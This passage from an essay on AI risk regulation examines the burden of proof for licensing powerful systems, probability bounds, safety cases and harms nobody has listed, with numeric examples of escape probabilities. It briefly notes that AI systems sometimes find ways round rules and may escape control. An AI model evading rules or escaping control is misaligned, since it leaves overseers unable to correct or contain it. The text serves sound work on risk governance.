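Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, because restrictions limit freedom. This argument is strong against a law that stops everyone from publishing a kind of software. It is weaker for a licence to deploy one powerful system, because the developer holds most of the evidence and the regulator can later reverse a refusal but may be unable to undo the system's escape. However, the case for putting the burden on the developer depends on whether any evidence could meet it. If none could, the licensing rule is a ban, and the legislature should debate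 it as a ban.

### What current proposals ask for

Touzet and colleagues describe one framework in which developers estimate the probability and size of the harm from each system, and regulators compare those estimates with limits set in advance. They leave the limits to policymakers because the limits depend on how much risk a society will accept. They note that most published assessments still measure only what a model can do. A score on a hacking test is an input to a risk estimate, but on its own it is weak evidence of how often attacks will succeed or how much damage they will cause.

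Their toolkit for uncertainty is almost entirely probabilistic. It consists of expert judgement, Monte Carlo simulation, Bayesian updating, Bayesian networks (diagrams in which each event's probability depends on the events that lead to it) and copulas (formulas for how several quantities vary together). It has no interval or p-box method. The networks and copulas address dependence, which mattered so much in the six-factor chain, but the analyst still has to choose the diagram or formula. Modellers of AI-aided cyber attacks have asked experts for lower and upper bounds as well as best guesses, then fitted a distribution to each set of answers and sampled from these distributions as if the factors were independent.

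Touzet and colleagues also recommend a ladder of methods from the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell. It starts with naming the hazard, followed by the worst case, a plausible upper bound, a single best estimate, and one curve for the chance of each level of loss. The top rung is a family of such curves, whose spread shows how far the sources disagree. Touzet and colleagues describe the ladder as a way to reduce uncertainty progressively, but replacing an upper bound with a best estimate may shorten the result without reducing uncertainty. The top rung is more promising, because a band drawn around the whole family would be a p-box for the curves the analyst considered, and a regulator could compare its edges with a limit.

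Another proposal they summarise, by Wisakanto and colleagues, uses broad bands of likelihood instead of exact probabilities. It multiplies the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability of harm given misuse. Multiplying the bands compounds their uncertainty. If each probability lies between 1% and 10%, the product lies between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³, the same bound for which the regulator's decision depended on the burden of proof.

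Developers often prefer a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In making one, they accept a heavy burden of proof. Suppose the argument needs ten claims to be true, and the developer wants at least 99.99% confidence that all ten are. Without any assumption about how the claims depend on each other, 99.999% confidence in each is enough, but 99.99% in each guarantees only 99.9% overall. Few claims about current AI systems could be made with either level of confidence.

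For the most severe harms, Touzet and colleagues argue that the probability must be zero. No estimate can establish this, since the upper bound would have to be exactly zero. They look instead to industries that require a system to survive a named failure however unlikely it is. An airliner must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. The United States Navy's submarine safety programme requires measurements and test records for certification and doesn't accept probabilistic assessments, because nobody can verify them. Such pass-or-fail tests are attractive when bounds are wide, because engineers can determine whether a system survives a failure without estimating how often that failure occurs.

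Engineers can test an aircraft against a short list of failures because they understand how it works. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that this approach doesn't yet work for AI. AI systems can do too many things for anyone to draw up a complete list, they sometimes find ways round the rules, and nobody can safely stage a real loss of control. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into systems whose safety developers could prove mathematically. Such a proof would cover only the failures its assumptions describe.

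### Harms that nobody has listed

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) explains why the list of harms will stay incomplete. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have imagined, and those that "God alone knows". A drug regulator has to estimate the probability of liver damage, but doctors already know what liver damage is. With advanced AI, regulators would also need probabilities for some harms that nobody has thought of.

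They propose to move as many harms as possible from the unimagined group to the imagined one. They base this on an American terrorism-insurance programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from an invented attack, such as a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over a particular street corner in Atlanta. An agency would write equally detailed AI scenarios, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. The agency would then publish the results and repeat the process.

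They also calculate what an analyst loses by skipping this exercise. If the analyst would have noticed a share π of an imagined risk anyway, the expected annual loss comes out too low by

(1 − π) × frequency × average loss

A scenario that would happen once in 1,000 years and cost $500 billion has an expected loss of $500 million a year. An analyst who would have noticed 40% of that risk underestimates the expected loss by $300 million a year. The formula covers only risks that somebody eventually imagines. Carpenter and colleagues say that nobody can detect the remaining risks, and warn that an analyst who has worked through many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate what remains.

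Although they don't discuss probability bounds, their point applies to them directly. An unlisted harm lies outside any calculated bound, as the groundwater route did in the spill example. In the licensing example, the safest system had an upper bound of 10⁻⁵. Let r be the annual probability of an escape by some route that the developer didn't list. The probability of an escape by any route is then at most

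10⁻⁵ + r

so the system meets the limit for certain only if r is no more than 0.00009. The developer has to defend that figure without being able to describe what it covers.

Unlisted harms don't change the decision to refuse the system with bounds of 10⁻³ to 1, since an extra route to escape can only raise the probability. Grossi's unknown ways to survive can reduce a lower bound to zero but can't raise an upper one. If both kinds of unknown are unlimited, the bounds on a catastrophe's probability always include values above and below the limit, so the burden of proof decides every application. A regulator who wants the evidence to affect decisions has to accept a judgement about how much the list leaves out.

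Each new scenario can also raise the upper bound on the total, so a developer who searches hard for dangers may look worse than one who stops early. If ten more scenarios each add as much as 10⁻⁵, the safest system's upper bound rises to 0.00011 and it fails, although the system hasn't changed. Carpenter and colleagues want the people who write the scenarios to be independent of those who assign probabilities to them. A licensing regime would similarly need someone other than the developer to write the scenarios, and every applicant would need to answer the same list.
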